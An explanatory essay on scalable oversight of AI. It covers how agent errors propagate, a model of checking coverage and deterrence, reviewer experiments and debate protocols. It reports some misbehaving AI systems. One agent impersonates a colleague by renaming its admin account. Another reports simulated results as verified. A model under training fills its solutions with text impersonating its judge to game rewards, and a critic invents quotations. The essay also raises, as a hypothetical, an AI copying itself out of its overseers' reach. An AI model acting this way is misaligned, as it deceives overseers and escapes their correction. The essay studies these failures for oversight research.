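An agent working through many steps can base all its later steps on its own mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and waited for a reply until the run ended 81 turns later.

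Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed runs, most of them by teams of agents answering questions. An AI system, Claude, read every run and recorded where the error entered, what happened to it and what might have stopped it. In the typical run, the error entered 18% of the way through, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. In a run of 100 steps, the error would enter at about step 18 and the failure would appear at about step 85. A person who needed a minute to read each step would take more than an hour to trace the failure back to its source. They would then have to find and redo the steps in between that had relied on the error.

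In 68 of the 95 runs, the agents could have caught the error sooner, because something that appeared before the failure contradicted the mistaken belief. They acted on it in only seven. In one run, an agent responsible for checking noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Usually the agent changed its next action but kept the mistaken belief.

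This sounds worse than it is, because Wang and colleagues looked only at runs that failed. If an agent had noticed its mistake and fixed it, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The results therefore describe uncorrected errors and can't be used to estimate how often agents correct themselves. They also depend on Claude's reading of each run. In 88 of the runs, people had already marked the step they considered decisive, and Claude's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time. Where the two differed, Claude more often picked an earlier step, such as a wrong assumption in the original plan.

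By Claude's assessment, an overseer who had found the error could have undone it in 35 of the 95 runs by returning the agent to its state just before that point. In another 56, the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restarted agent would have repeated the mistake unless the overseer also corrected that fault.

Nearly all of these agents worked in closed test environments, where a failed run does no lasting damage. An agent in a real company might have sent emails, paid invoices or changed other people's files by the time anybody notices the mistake. Restoring the agent's memory would not undo any of this. In the simulated company, restoring it would have left an administrator's account under the name Alex Turner until somebody noticed and changed it back.

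## What happens when output grows faster than checking

Detection rates cover only outputs that somebody examines. Once an AI system produces more than people have time to examine, errors also escape because nobody looks at them. A simple model that counts both these errors and the ones reviewers miss shows how a more accurate AI system can still leave more errors in use.

### Coverage and escaped errors

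Suppose an AI system produces N outputs and a share e of them are faulty. Checking one output takes t hours, and the checkers have H hours between them. They choose outputs at random, and d is their detection rate. Then:

- coverage is s = H/(N × t), or 1 if the checkers have time for everything
- the number of escaped errors is N × e × (1 − s × d)
- finding one error takes t/(e × d) hours of checking on average

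A checker who reviews 25.2 outputs an hour, a rate taken from research on AI help for checkers, can review 1,008 in a 40-hour week. If the system produces 10,000 outputs that week, the checker reviews about 10% of them. If 5% of all outputs are faulty and the checker notices 70% of the faults in those reviewed, the checker finds about 35 of the 500 errors and misses about 465. The 70% is a generous assumption, since people in several experiments missed at least half of the errors.

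| Outputs | Error rate | Hours of checking | Coverage | Errors found | Errors escaped | Hours per error found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5% | 40 | 10% | 35 | 465 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 5% | 40 | 1% | 35 | 4,965 | 1.1 |
| 100,000 | 2.5% | 40 | 1% | 18 | 2,482 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 40 | 10% | 7 | 93 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 5% | 397 | 100% | 350 | 150 | 1.1 |

While coverage is below 100%, the number of errors found is H × e × d/t, which doesn't depend on the number of outputs, N. The checker finds 35 errors whether the system produces 10,000 outputs or 100,000, so all 4,500 additional errors escape. If output grows tenfold and the error rate halves, about 2,480 errors escape, more than five times the original 465. To keep the number at 465, the error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.47%.

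Greater accuracy also makes checking look like a poor use of time. At an error rate of 1%, finding one error takes about 5.7 hours of checking, and at 0.1% it takes about 57. A manager who sees a checker spend more than a week finding one mistake will be tempted to cut the hours, even if the mistakes that escape do as much harm as before.

The model keeps d fixed, which is too optimistic because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. But it also has checkers choose outputs at random, which is too pessimistic because someone who can tell which outputs are risky will find more errors in the same time.

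### Better judgments from the same hours

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks this shortage of time is the central problem for scalable oversight. He expects AI systems to take a great many actions, any one of which a person could understand after enough study. He thinks this case will matter more in practice than the one people often use to motivate the field, in which AI actions are too subtle for any human to understand. With so many actions to check, overseers have to decide how much human time to spend on each one, and that determines how subtle a fault they can catch. On this view, a good oversight method produces better judgments from the same amount of human time. In the coverage model, it would raise d, lower t, or both.

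Shlegeris also distinguishes a shortage of checks from a delay in checking. If one person had to approve each of the 10,000 outputs in the example before anyone used it, the last would wait about ten weeks. An AI agent that needs approval for each risky step could spend most of its time idle, which gives its owner a reason to stop requiring approval.

### When a random sample is enough

Low coverage does little harm if the aim is to learn how an AI system generally behaves, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on total output. In the example, the 1,008 checks find faults in about 3.5% of the outputs checked, with a 95% margin of error of about 1.1 percentage points. The margin would be much the same if the system produced ten million outputs. The checker would still need to know the detection rate to work out that the true error rate is 5%. Reinforcement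 learning from human feedback likewise relies on ratings of only some outputs.

A sample can deter cheating as well. Let G be what an AI system gains from a cheat and L the penalty if a checker catches it. The chance of getting caught is s × d, so cheating doesn't pay if

s × d × L > G

If reviewers check 10% of a system's output and detect 70% of the cheating in what they check, each instance of cheating has about a 7% chance of being caught, and the penalty has to be at least 14 times the gain to deter it. If they check only 1%, the penalty has to be about 142 times the gain. Repeated cheating is easier to catch: at 7% per instance, a system that cheats ten times has a 52% chance of being caught at least once, and one that cheats 50 times has a 97% chance.

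Deterrence works only if the system can't predict which outputs people will check. Penalties also fail against any kind of cheat that checkers never recognise, because d is zero and no value of L makes the left-hand side larger than G. A penalty deters little if a successful cheat would leave the overseers unable to impose it, for instance because the system has copied itself to computers they don't control.

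Irreversible actions need a much stricter standard, because a penalty afterwards doesn't undo the harm. If one of the 10,000 outputs would do serious, permanent damage, it has a 93% chance of going undetected with 40 hours of checking. If people checked every output once, which would take 397 hours, the chance would still be 30%. Four separate checks of every output would reduce it to below 1% if the checkers' mistakes were independent, but would take almost 1,600 hours.

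An overseer can avoid most of this work by checking only a sample of routine outputs and reserving full review for irreversible actions. Forty hours is enough for four checks on each of 252 actions. The plan depends on recognising irreversible actions in advance and keeping their number down.

### Checkers who trust the generator too much

The coverage model takes the hours of checking as given, but checkers often decide for themselves how closely to look. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models that decision. Let q be the share of drafts with an error, and κ the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there. The chance of finding it within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. An error costs R minutes to repair if the checker finds it and c minutes if it escapes. The checking time that minimises the total is

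V = κ × ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R)

If q is below q†, checking isn't worthwhile. Lijo's example has κ = 5, R = 10 and c = 600, so q† is about 0.85%. A checker should spend about 18 minutes on each draft if 30% of drafts are wrong, and about six minutes if 3% are. In both cases, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A better AI system therefore saves the checker time without reducing that share, until its drafts are good enough to need no checking.

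This result assumes that checkers know the true error rate, account for the full harm of an error they miss, and have as much time as they want. If they believe the error rate is 3% when it is 30%, they spend six minutes on each draft and let through ten times as many errors. They also look more productive, because the harm from those errors falls on somebody else later.

Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5. The reviewer checked short briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings, and some briefs had one planted error. It could look up one figure at a time. Under its instructions, each lookup counted as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

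In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 drafts contained an error. The reviewer let no errors through when its instructions gave the true rate. When they gave a rate of 3%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft, checked nothing in 29 of the 40, and let a wrong figure through in nine. It corrected the error every time it looked up a figure that exposed it, so errors escaped only because it hadn't looked up those figures. Based on the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes from escaped errors.

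At the 3% error rate the reviewer was given, leaving a draft unchecked would lose an expected 18 minutes, while a full check would take 27. A single lookup would have reduced the expected total to about 15 minutes, because it catches roughly a third of the errors. Most of the damage still came from the false rate, and a warning didn't fix this. When Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified in 26 of 40 reviews but checked nothing in those 26.

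The test covers one model that had explicit prices to follow, so it provides little evidence about people. It does identify a danger in systems where one AI checks another, because whoever supplies the generator's track record can reduce the checking. An accurate record from easy tasks could do this as effectively as a false one. Lijo calculates that checking in the earlier example could safely stop only after about 352 drafts of the same kind had been checked without an error.

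The experiment also bears on whether to check many outputs quickly or a few thoroughly. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup per draft, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. Nine lookups spread over nine drafts would therefore find nearly three times as many errors as nine lookups on one draft. Quick checks suit an overseer who is sampling routine work, but a brief needs a full check if an error in it could not be corrected later.

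### Whether checking capacity can keep up

Hiring more checkers raises coverage, but growing output uses up the gain. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) examines this for institutions such as patent offices, courts and scientific journals, where anyone can submit work and AI makes submissions easy to produce. If the number of submissions multiplied by the time each needs exceeds the reviewers' capacity, reviewers either leave some submissions unread or read them less thoroughly. Patent examination provides some evidence for the second effect. Research that Naito cites found that when promotions left examiners fewer hours for each application, they searched less and granted more patents, which were less likely to be valid.

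If the work grows by a fixed percentage each year while capacity grows by a fixed amount, the work eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at first. Suppose the work grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise constant. Doubling the number of reviewers then delays the overload by only 2.6 years (ln 2/ln 1.3), and a one-time 95% cut in the work delays it by 11.4 years. Halving the growth rate nearly doubles the time remaining, however long that is. Naito therefore prefers slowing the growth of submissions to helping reviewers work faster.

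Under the proposed measures, an institution would score each submission on features it can count, such as length and number of references, without judging the content. It would also cap the hours its reviewers spend. Anyone who submitted unusually long or numerous pieces would have to give up time, for example by waiting in person at an office. In simulations, these measures delayed the overload by a median of three years compared with only adding reviewers. That estimate depends on assumed values because nobody has tried the scheme, and in most runs the delay disappeared if submitters learned to get around the score within about six years.

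Waiting deters people who submit many low-value items, but it wouldn't deter someone who expects to gain $10,000 from a single submission and can pay another person $30 an hour to wait. In Naito's example, the submission is heavy enough to double the basic waiting time, and that basic time would still have to exceed 166 hours to deter this person.

Naito's argument applies only partly to a company overseeing its own AI agents. Naito assumes that the institution can't control how much work arrives, but a company can run fewer agents. Naito also assumes that AI tools speed up reviewers by a limited factor, because a person accountable for the result would have to verify an AI checker's work too. That seems too strict, because an overseer can test an AI checker on a sample of outputs with known errors, which takes far less time than repeating all its checks.

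However, the test measures the checker's detection rate only for the kinds of error in the sample. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns that AI checkers create false confidence if they share the generator's faults. Suppose an AI checker reviews all 10,000 outputs from the first example and catches 90% of ordinary errors, but 200 of the 500 errors are of a kind that neither it nor the generator can detect. It catches 270 errors and misses 230. Adding a second checker of the same type would still leave 203 undetected. If the overseer had tested the checker only on ordinary errors, its measured detection rate would still be 90%, and coverage would be 100%.

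That warning belongs to a wider model of which work companies will verify. The model assigns each task a cost of automating it, which falls as computing power and knowledge grow, and a cost of verifying it:

cost to verify = w × t_fb/S

Here w is an expert's pay, t_fb is how long it takes to find out whether the task went well, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A compile error shows up in milliseconds, while a bad investment may take years to show. Experience reduces the cost because an expert can anticipate some outcomes without waiting for them. But if pay rises faster than experience, the best experts become the most expensive way to verify a task.

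Companies automate a task when that costs less than human labour, and verify the results when that costs less than their verification budget. Some tasks are cheap enough to automate but too expensive to verify, and under the model companies will often automate them anyway. The number of such tasks depends partly on the law. Companies have a reason to budget for more verification when they have to pay for the damage their AI systems cause, but not when they can pass it on to others.

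Automation can also reduce the number of people who can check AI's work. People gain much of their expertise by doing routine work early in their careers, and they lose that training if AI does the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* cites a 16% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, though this doesn't show that anyone has become worse at checking.

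The model assumes that automation keeps getting cheaper while human experience grows slowly, so its conclusion that the gap will widen follows largely from its premises. It also counts the wait for an outcome as a cost, even if the checking itself takes an hour. This makes sense for someone who is liable for the result, but it overstates the labour involved. The model does not estimate how quickly the gap is growing. Researchers could observe this at software companies, which already use AI on a large scale.

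### What happened in software

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their output with AI within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study measured output in pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The changes also got larger, so developers hadn't just split the same work into smaller pieces.

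Because more developers were contributing, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. Given the growth in total pull requests, this means the number with no human review rose roughly ninefold. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

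The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39% to 21%, while about half were still approved without comment. The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout. Because there were more reviewers, the total number of changes that received a comment rose by about two-thirds, but output roughly tripled. This fits the coverage model, which predicts that the share of work that gets a careful review will fall whenever output grows faster than checking capacity.

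The model also predicts more escaped errors, but the evidence for this is less clear. The share of changes that developers later reversed, or *reverted*, fell slightly. If human review had been preventing many serious faults and nothing had replaced it, that share would probably have risen sharply. Perhaps the automated reviewers caught the faults, or the AI-written code contained fewer of them.

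Flat revert rates are still weak evidence that few errors escaped. A fault leads to a revert only if somebody notices it, so less careful review could even lower the rate for a while. Revert rates are also a poor measure of security holes and of code that will be hard to maintain. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for pull requests in general, although He and colleagues couldn't tell whether the bugs were old or new. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but that slower damage remains possible.

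Reviewers can check the same share of changes but give each one less attention. In the projects examined in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), people reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. But they wrote only about half as many comments per thousand lines as they had then, whether or not AI had written the code. The code may have become cleaner or more repetitive, but reviewers may also have been skimming, in which case they caught a smaller share of the errors.

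Elsewhere the extra code seems to have been held up before reaching users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compares the work of more than 100,000 developers on the website GitHub before and after they adopted AI tools. With the full range of tools, including agents that work alone, developers recorded 180% more changes to code. They worked on 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people install. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise.

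Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to stages of the work that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25 between AI output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. To see how strong this is, let X be the amount of AI-written code and P the human effort at the next stage, both equal to 1 at the start and equally important. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

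Y = (½X⁻³ + ½P⁻³)^(−1/3)

If X grows without limit while P stays at 1, Y rises only to 1.26. Unlimited AI-written code would then increase output by 26%.

This bottleneck is partly reassuring for oversight, because much of the code apparently had to wait for a person before release. But the data don't show how much of the delay came from review rather than other work, such as deciding what to build, or how well people checked what they released. Lines of code rose to about 17 times their earlier level and releases to 1.3 times, so developers wrote about 13 times as much code per release. A person who approves a release now has far more to read, unless much of that code was never released.

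The company that He and colleagues studied responded to the same pressure differently. It kept accepting changes at almost the earlier rate by letting many of them bypass human review. Both outcomes fit the coverage model, in which work that exceeds people's capacity to check it either waits or goes ahead unchecked. A company can choose between the two, but a target for accepted changes, like the one this company's engineers had, favours letting work go ahead unchecked.

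### When the generator is more capable than the checker

More hours and more checkers help only if the checkers can recognise the errors. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how the success of oversight depends on the difference in ability between the overseer and the model it oversees. The study had weaker AI models oversee stronger ones in four games: a debate, the hidden-role party game Mafia, a contest over backdoors hidden in code, and a wargame. It estimated how performance in each game changes with a model's general ability, expressed as an Elo rating. In chess, which uses the same scale, a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect to score about 9% of the available points.

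Engels and colleagues used these estimates to study *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which, once trusted, oversees a stronger one still. With a total gap of 400 points, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in the debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the backdoor game and 9.4% in the wargame. The rates fall further as the system at the top gets stronger.

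Succeeding in one of these games differs from noticing a fault in a piece of work, so the percentages can't be used directly as detection rates. But they indicate how little full coverage might achieve against a much more capable generator. If checkers examined all 10,000 outputs in the earlier example with a detection rate of 10%, they would miss 450 of the 500 errors, almost as many as when one person checked a tenth of the outputs at 70%. The results also concern AI systems playing to win against their overseer, so they are a poor guide to honest mistakes, which may be much easier to find. The debate's higher rate could mean that arguing before a judge helps the weaker side, or only that this game is harder for the stronger side to win.

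## Debate, in which an opposing AI points to the error

In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, and each has a reason to expose the other's errors. The judge can leave the searching to the debaters and assess only the errors they point out. Debate relies on this division of work because confirming a reported error usually takes much less work than finding it.

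### The 2018 proposal

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. Two systems see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge decides which of them gave more true and useful information. One side's gain is the other's loss. A model learns the game by playing against a copy of itself, as Go programs do. After training, it can answer questions without an opponent.

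The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". This reverses Brandolini's adage. A liar has to defend a false story against an opponent with the same abilities, who needs to find only one weak point. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of two AIs debating where someone should go on vacation. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never hears most of the arguments about either place, because a debate follows only one path through a huge tree of possible arguments and counterarguments. If both sides always choose their strongest reply, that path is evidence about the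 whole tree.

A debate about prime numbers shows how quickly two debaters can narrow a dispute. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below one million, when there are 78,498, and has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to 78,500, so at least one is false, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half again. After about 20 rounds they are arguing about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime.

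Debate could also help with "every" claims, which usually have no short certificate. Let q be the question, x Alice's statement, y Bob's reply and H the judge's verdict. Alice can win a two-step debate if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1

meaning that she can make a statement that survives every possible reply. The judge doesn't have to try every reply, because Bob will choose the most damaging one. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. With perfect play, debates of reasonable length can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes both NP and coNP. It consists of the questions that a computer can answer with a limited amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time.

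Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a simple image classifier that received only six pixels of each image, and its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when debaters chose the pixels. This was an easy case for honesty because the debaters couldn't lie about the pixels they showed.

### Narrowing a dispute over code

Suppose an AI system submits a 1,000-line change to a file-sharing program and claims that no user can open another user's private files. Reading the whole change would again take a reviewer nearly 17 hours. A second AI system objects that line 637 skips the permission check when a file has no name. The first replies that line 212 rejects files without names. The second answers that line 212 runs only for files uploaded through the website. The dispute is now about when line 212 runs, and the reviewer can settle it by reading a few lines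 of code or by uploading a nameless file without using the website.

Software engineers have reduced reviewers' work in a similar way. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes AI agents that draft fixes for XLA, a program that translates machine-learning code into instructions for computer chips. Without restrictions, the agents often changed hundreds of lines at once, which was a heavy burden for reviewers. When the agents had to submit a small change with a minimal failing test, an expert could verify in seconds that the bug was real. Other AI systems also looked for flaws in each fix before a person saw it. But a failing test proves only that the old code is wrong, so someone still has to judge the fix.

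If the second system raises no objection, that is good evidence that the code is correct, but only if the system would probably have found and reported any flaw.

### How few bits a judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, calculated how little a judge needs to read. They define the *debate query complexity* of a problem as the smallest number of bits (zeros and ones) that a judge must inspect to reach the right verdict, provided the honest side plays well. This measure doesn't include the length of the debate.

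Their main tool is *cross-examination*, an idea that Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* (2020). In the 2026 version, the debaters disagree about the output of a circuit, which is a computation made of many small steps called gates. Each gate combines two bits into one, for example by AND or OR. The debate then has three steps:

1. Alice, who claims that the output is 0, writes down the value of every gate.
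2. Bob, who claims that it is 1, points to one gate whose value doesn't follow from its inputs. If Alice's own final value is 1, he points to that instead.
3. The judge checks only the place Bob pointed to. If Bob is right about it, he wins, and otherwise Alice does.

Suppose a circuit has three gates and the inputs 1, 1, 0 and 1. Gate A computes 1 AND 1, which is 1. Gate B computes 0 OR 1, which is 1. Gate C computes A AND B, so the output is 1. To claim that the output is 0, Alice can write the wrong value for gate C, and Bob will point to gate C. Or she can write 0 for gate B, so that 0 for gate C follows correctly, and Bob will point to gate B. She can move the false step but can't remove it, because the output would be right if every gate's value followed from its inputs.

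It takes log₂(s) bits to name one gate out of s. The judge also reads the gate's value and its two inputs, so the total is at most

log₂(circuit size) + 3

A circuit with 2^20 gates, or about a million, therefore needs 20 + 3 = 23 bits. Doubling the circuit's size adds only one bit.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues extend this result to every problem that debate can efficiently decide. They prove that these are exactly the problems that debate can decide with O(log n) queries, so the number of bits the judge reads grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of the input length n. In their proof, Alice writes out the judge's own reasoning as a circuit, and Bob points to a false step in it. The judge can't do much better than this, because if the answer can depend on every bit of the input, the judge needs at least log₂(n) queries, which is about 20 for an input of a million bits.

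Twenty-three bits is very little to read, but bits are a poor measure of human effort. A judge can check the one-bit output of an AND gate in a second. A disputed step about whether an experiment had a suitable control group also has a one-bit answer, but working it out could take an expert all day.

### What the proof assumes

The proof gives both debaters unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the false gate if there is one. It also assumes that everyone agrees on the circuit in advance. Nobody has such a circuit for deciding whether a program is safe to use, and people would have to agree on what "safe" means before building one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list as an open problem whether the number of queries stays low when debaters have limited computing power or when a question depends on human values.

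The judge must also be right about every step that a debater might choose. Suppose Alice has honestly written out a million steps, and the judge would misjudge one in 10,000 of them. A dishonest Bob can then win by pointing to any of about 100 steps. If Bob knows the judge's weaknesses, a judge who is right about 99.99% of steps could still decide every debate wrongly. Debate is efficient because the opponent chooses which step the judge examines, but this also makes the judge's systematic errors easy to exploit.

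Even when these assumptions hold, somebody has to search for the error. Bob may have to recompute all million gates to find the false one. A computer can do this in well under a second, and an AI system can read 1,000 lines of code much faster than a person can. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes the difficulty of finding a subtle flaw as "offloaded" to the AI systems. Moving the search to a machine helps an overseer who is short of time, but it doesn't help with obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find with reasonable effort.

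Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) worked out how much searching remains for a class of problems that debaters can break into smaller claims, in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose a claim counts as true if most papers in a field support it, and Alice says two-thirds of them do. If the claim is false, at most half do, so she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. Someone who checks a random paper from her list of supporters therefore has a probability of at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four, of finding an error. Checking ten random papers would reveal an error about 94% of the time.

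If she says instead that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, one mistake could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under the new protocol, he can win by showing that her argument depends this heavily on single pieces of evidence. This rule seems sensible for fuzzy questions, although it would also exclude some sound arguments.

In a longer debate, Alice has to break down whichever smaller claim Bob picks, and so on for several levels. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of picking a false claim at each of five levels, he needs 4^5, or about 1,000, attempts to follow the error to the last level. Checking everything would mean examining 99^5, or about 9.5 billion, claims. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use human judgment only by asking questions and receiving answers. Good rules can therefore greatly shorten the opponent's search,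 but they can't eliminate it.

### Doubly-efficient debate

In the original debate proposal, an honest debater might need an impossibly long search to expose a lie. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed protocols that avoid this. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater needs only O(T log T) steps to win, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. For a million steps, T log₂ T is about 20 million. The number of human judgments does not grow with T, and the protocols still work if people don't always give the same answer to the same question.

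One example is a long legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions of dollars. The debaters would examine the whole contract, while a human rater would read only a small, fixed number of sentences from it.

In exchange, the debaters must be able to write out their full reasoning in steps that a careful person could check. Some AI judgments may not have reasoning of this kind. A model trained on millions of medical scans might correctly recognise a disease from a statistical pattern that nobody can put into words. Even if a complete argument exists, it could be too long for the model to produce.

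A constant number of judgments per debate can also add up to a lot of work. If a person took one minute to judge each debate, judging one debate for each of 10,000 outputs would take 167 hours, or more than four working weeks. Irving and colleagues expected this problem and suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and judge most debates.

### Debates about a text the judge can't see

Most early experiments used questions about short stories. The debaters read the whole story, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. The experiments usually compared debate with *consultancy*, in which one adviser argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions.

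Debates of one or two turns didn't significantly improve judges' accuracy. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues then tried longer debates between people, with members of New York University's debate team. The judges eventually reached about 84% accuracy, roughly ten percentage points more than with consultancy, according to the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Debates were also 68% as long as consultancies, so judges had less to read. But even after several months of practice, judges were confidently wrong on 6 or 7% of questions.

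Akbir Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with a baseline of 60%. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes how judges also became more accurate as the models got better at winning debates. This is some of the best evidence for the 2018 claim, because more persuasive debaters could instead have misled the judges more often.

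These results probably overstate how much debate would help an overseer. The judges lacked evidence that the debaters could quote accurately to them, whereas an overseer often has all the evidence but can't work out what it means. Consultancy is also a weak comparison when the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time, because in those cases the judge hears only arguments for that answer.

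### Debates in which the judge sees everything

Debate helped much less when the judge had the same information as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested weaker models as judges of stronger ones on a wide range of tasks. On tasks without an information gap, debate did not significantly outperform asking the judge model for the answer directly.

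Debates about code were also disappointing. *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes experiments in which people who couldn't program judged coding questions after two language models argued for opposite answers. DeepMind's safety report calls the findings mostly negative. The judges knew less than a real code reviewer would, but the experiments suggest that pointing to the disputed line isn't enough if the judge can't understand it.

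Debate can even do harm. In early 2026, Elasky and Nakasako compared it with consultancy under 16 conditions, using AI judges. Debate did worse in 11, about the same in four and better in one. In one analysis, two-sided debate changed 21% of the judge's verdicts, and 76% of those changes reduced accuracy. Consultancy changed 4.6% of verdicts. Elasky and Nakasako were particularly concerned about cases where both debaters were wrong, because debate made the judge less likely to notice the error.

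*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) later identified conditions under which debate might help. In the experiment, one model solved a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with the solution. Debate improved the judge's combined score for recognising right and wrong answers by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairs of models tested, and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from the judge rejecting wrong solutions it would otherwise have accepted.

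In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections without verifying them. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but an overseer could easily test both conditions before relying on debate. Further rounds of argument added nothing in this experiment, and a single critique gave nearly all of the benefit with less computation.

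### Human and AI judges in 2026

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested whether debate could correct people who started with a false belief. Their five human experiments had 507 participants in total and covered little-known scientific and technological topics. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to misjudge a claim about how the United States regulated them. About half of the judges began with the wrong general belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

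| Judge and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41% | 58% |
| People, consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Groups of people, debate and weighted vote | 46% | 65% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 85% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85% | 79% |

Debate clearly helped the human judges, but 58% is a modest score on questions with two possible answers. An overseer who was wrong 42% of the time couldn't safely approve anything important. The improvement from 51% to 58% on related questions the debaters hadn't discussed could easily be due to chance.

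Results for AI judges were mixed, and the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could also be due to chance. These two models could already answer most of the questions correctly, so debate had fewer errors to correct. Adding more AI judges didn't significantly improve accuracy either. When panels of similar judges discussed the question, a minority with the right answer gave it up more often than a minority with the wrong answer adopted the right one. In panels of different kinds of judges, the opposite happened. So discussion doesn't reliably favour the right answer, and a panel's mistakes may depend on which judges are in it.

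### Training a model against a critic

Debate may be more useful in training than for judging individual answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers. In one version, it assessed the solution without a critic. In the other, a critic first argued that the solution was wrong, and the model being trained learned both to solve problems and to act as the critic.

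Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge. When training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. The judge's assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500, and the rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge largely kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones for much longer.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The difference between the first two peaks is small, but the debate-trained model stayed near its peak while the one trained without debate got worse. This matters for tasks with no known answers, where developers can't tell when to stop training.

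The critic also tried to fool the judge with bold type and capital letters, and it invented quotations from the solution when facing a weakened judge. Without a length limit, the critic soon won nearly every debate, and accuracy collapsed. The researchers fixed this with a limit of up to 150 words, which may also prevent a critic from explaining a subtle flaw. A critic can allege an imaginary flaw as easily as any other falsehood, so the refutation itself can recreate Brandolini's problem. A further reply from the solver helped a weak judge but not a stronger one.

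Persuading the judge also proved to be a separate skill from knowing the correct answer. When the researchers gave a critic the correct answers during training, it learned to classify solutions accurately but was slow to learn to convince the judge, perhaps because the judge was inconsistent or resistant to changing its verdict.

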